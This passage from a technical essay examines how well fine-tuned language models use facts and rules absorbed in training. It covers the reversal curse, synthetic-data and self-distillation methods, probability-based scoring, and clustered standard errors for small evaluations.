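In both studies, the gap shrank when the training data included additional texts written by a model with the facts in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse single sentences, and also draw conclusions from one document while the whole training set was in its prompt. Fine-tuning on these texts and the originals often worked better than putting the originals in the prompt.

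Park and colleagues compared training on paraphrases, paragraphs about implications, and questions with answers. The questions and answers worked best, and for the larger models they almost closed the gap in mathematics and coding. Paraphrases did little for the 14-billion-parameter model, although they had been essential for Pangolin. When the researchers put the news item in front of each question and answer during training, the model learned almost nothing, probably because it could copy the answer from the news item without storing it.

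These training methods are useful, but they change what the test measures. The extra texts, like the varied documents about cakes, can contain conclusions that the model would otherwise have to infer, such as "glon are less dangerous than femp". The smaller gap shows that fine-tuning can make a fact usable, but not that the original statement was enough to do so.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, taught through examples. With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt usually worked better than fine-tuning on them. When the researchers fine-tuned on eight examples, adding a remark about the type of expression before each answer improved the score. Adding the remark after the answer did not improve it, and neither did adding random statements about mathematics, a control that rules out a benefit from extra mathematical text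 of any kind. Since remarks after the answer did not help, the benefit seems to have come from reasoning at test time, as with a chain of thought.

More recent methods skip the extra texts and train a model to imitate the answers it gives with help. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used one copy of a model with a demonstration in its prompt to correct another copy that has no demonstration. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning both on new skills and on facts about 2025 natural disasters.

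The researchers also report that, on a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% with a demonstration. The demonstration was an expert's response to the same problem, so the prompt contained the answer. The researchers read 50 of the model's responses and found sound reasoning in all of them, which suggests that it wasn't simply copying. Even so, a prompt that contains the answer sets a higher ceiling for the model's score than one that contains only a rule.

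Correcting a model's own attempts may suit teaching skills better than teaching arbitrary facts. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) taught models the contents of documents, including random codes that no model could guess. Correcting the model's own attempts worked less well than training it on answers from a copy that had read the document, and it was least efficient when the document added the most information the model couldn't infer. Marmot's rule is arbitrary, like the random codes.

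### A score that can detect a weak effect

A test that counts only correct answers can miss a rule that has shifted the model's probabilities slightly. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such shifts. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They taught the models 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings.

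When a question gave a description and asked for the name, the largest model's accuracy was 96.7% if it had learned the description first and 0.0% if it had learned the name first. Guessing at random from the 30 names in the other group would also score zero, and guessing from the 30 names in the right group would score 3.3%.

The researchers then compared two probabilities for each fact that the model had learned with the name first:

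difference = ln *P*(correct name | description) − ln *P*(random name | description)

In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.0028% and 0.0034%. If training had made the correct name ten times as likely, its log-probability would have risen by 2.3, but accuracy would have stayed at zero because the model would still almost never have produced the name.

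None of the 12 runs, three for each of four model sizes, showed a significant difference. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.8 in all but one run, so the test should have detected a tenfold increase but could have missed a doubling (a rise of 0.7).

In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was less likely than the random one. The choice of baseline may explain this. According to the paper, the random name came from the fine-tuning set, which also contained names that the model had learned to produce after a description. Lampinen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model is much more likely to produce such names. If the random names included them, the baseline was too high and could have hidden a small effect.

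A better baseline keeps the name the same and changes the description:

difference = ln *P*(name | its own description) − ln *P*(name | another description)

A name that is likely in every context then gains no advantage. In a smaller experiment with Llama-7b, the researchers made this comparison for one celebrity and again found no difference. This result supports their conclusion, but the experiment covered only one fact and trained a short prefix to the prompt instead of the model's weights.

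Comparing the same words after two different prompts also answers an objection from Park and colleagues, who avoided probability scores because they partly measure how familiar a string of words is. The comparison removes most of the effect of familiarity. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends probabilities for tests without written reasoning because they eliminate the randomness of sampling one answer. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds.

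When the prompt included the fact, GPT-3 models reversed it 97% to 100% of the time. But apart from three worked examples, the prompt contained only that fact, so a model could succeed by copying the one relevant name. Lampinen and colleagues used a harder test, in which their model had to find the right celebrity among all the others, and it still scored almost perfectly.

Another experiment in *The Reversal Curse* used instructions, which are closer to rules. Llama models learned either "Answer this question with this answer" or "Answer with this answer when you see this question". On questions not demonstrated in training, they scored above 80% in the first case and below 7% in the second. Picking one of the 1,100 learned answers at random would be right about 0.1% of the time, so even a few percent could look like transfer. The researchers attribute those correct answers to guesses that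 fit the type of question. A model asked for a favorite childhood book can name any book it has learned as an answer and will sometimes be right, so the proper baseline is a random answer of the right type.

The failure also appeared with real people. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of celebrities, but given those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. Llama models showed the same pattern without the privacy training that might have made GPT-4 reluctant to answer.

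Newer training methods reduce the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the training data raised a billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model has a single, flexible record of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models whose training allowed reversals and found signs that they had stored the two directions as separate entries.

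### Seven rules and 700 questions

A difference between two scores needs a margin of error, whatever the baseline. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating these margins, most published evaluations still leave them out.

Berglund and colleagues tested their seven chatbots with 100 questions each, and GPT-3-175B averaged 36%. If the 700 answers were independent, the standard error would be:

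√(0.36 × 0.64 / 700) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

The 95% interval would then be about 32% to 39%. But the scores for the seven rules were 0, 0, 10, 10, 60, 70 and 100%. Once we know which chatbot a question is about, we can often predict whether the model will get it right, so the hundredth question about Pangolin tells us almost nothing new. Treating each rule's score as one observation gives:

standard error = standard deviation of the rule scores / √(number of rules) = 0.40 / √7 = 0.15

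That is 15 points, more than eight times as large. The usual 95% interval for seven observations runs from about −2% to 73%.

This wide interval applies to how well the model would do with other rules of this kind. For these seven chatbots alone, the 700 questions give a precise estimate. The published error bars measure neither uncertainty, since they come from repeating the fine-tuning three times and testing the same seven rules each time.

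Miller recommends calculating standard errors by group whenever questions come in related sets. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, this made the standard error about three times as large. When the answers in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation.

The lower limit of −2% is impossible, a sign that the method is unreliable with so few rules. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that standard intervals were usually too narrow. With 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. When questions were grouped and samples were small, Miller's correction also gave inaccurate intervals. Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods, which can give each group its own success rate and never produce a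 score below zero.

Comparing two models on the same rules makes the difference between their scores less uncertain, because a hard rule is usually hard for both. GPT-3-175B beat the smaller curie by an average of 7 points. If each model had faced a different set of seven rules, the standard error of that difference would be about 20 points. Subtracting the scores rule by rule reduces it to 6. The 7-point difference is still uncertain, but the 26-point difference between the largest and smallest GPT-3 models, with a standard error of 12, is more convincing. The replication with other tasks adds more evidence than extra questions about the same seven chatbots would.

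The mathematics result in *New News* calls for the same caution, because it rests on only 15 items. Each item had five questions, and the researchers asked each question five times. With accuracy near 50%, 375 independent answers would give a standard error of 2.6 points. But if a model either understands an item or doesn't, there are only 15 observations, and the standard error is 13 points. A gap described as "almost closed" could then still be sizable. The probability test in *The Reversal Curse* avoided this problem by averaging ten prompts for each fact and treating the 30 averages as the data.

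We can estimate how many independent questions a test is worth. With *k* rules, *q* questions per rule and a correlation ρ between answers about the same rule:

equivalent independent questions = *kq* / (1 + (*q* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of questions ranges from 700 if ρ is 0 to seven if ρ is 1. The scores for GPT-3-175B imply a ρ of about 0.64, and the table uses that value for other designs.

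| Rules | Questions per rule | Total questions | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 11 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 11 |
| 14 | 50 | 700 | 22 |
| 70 | 10 | 700 | 104 |
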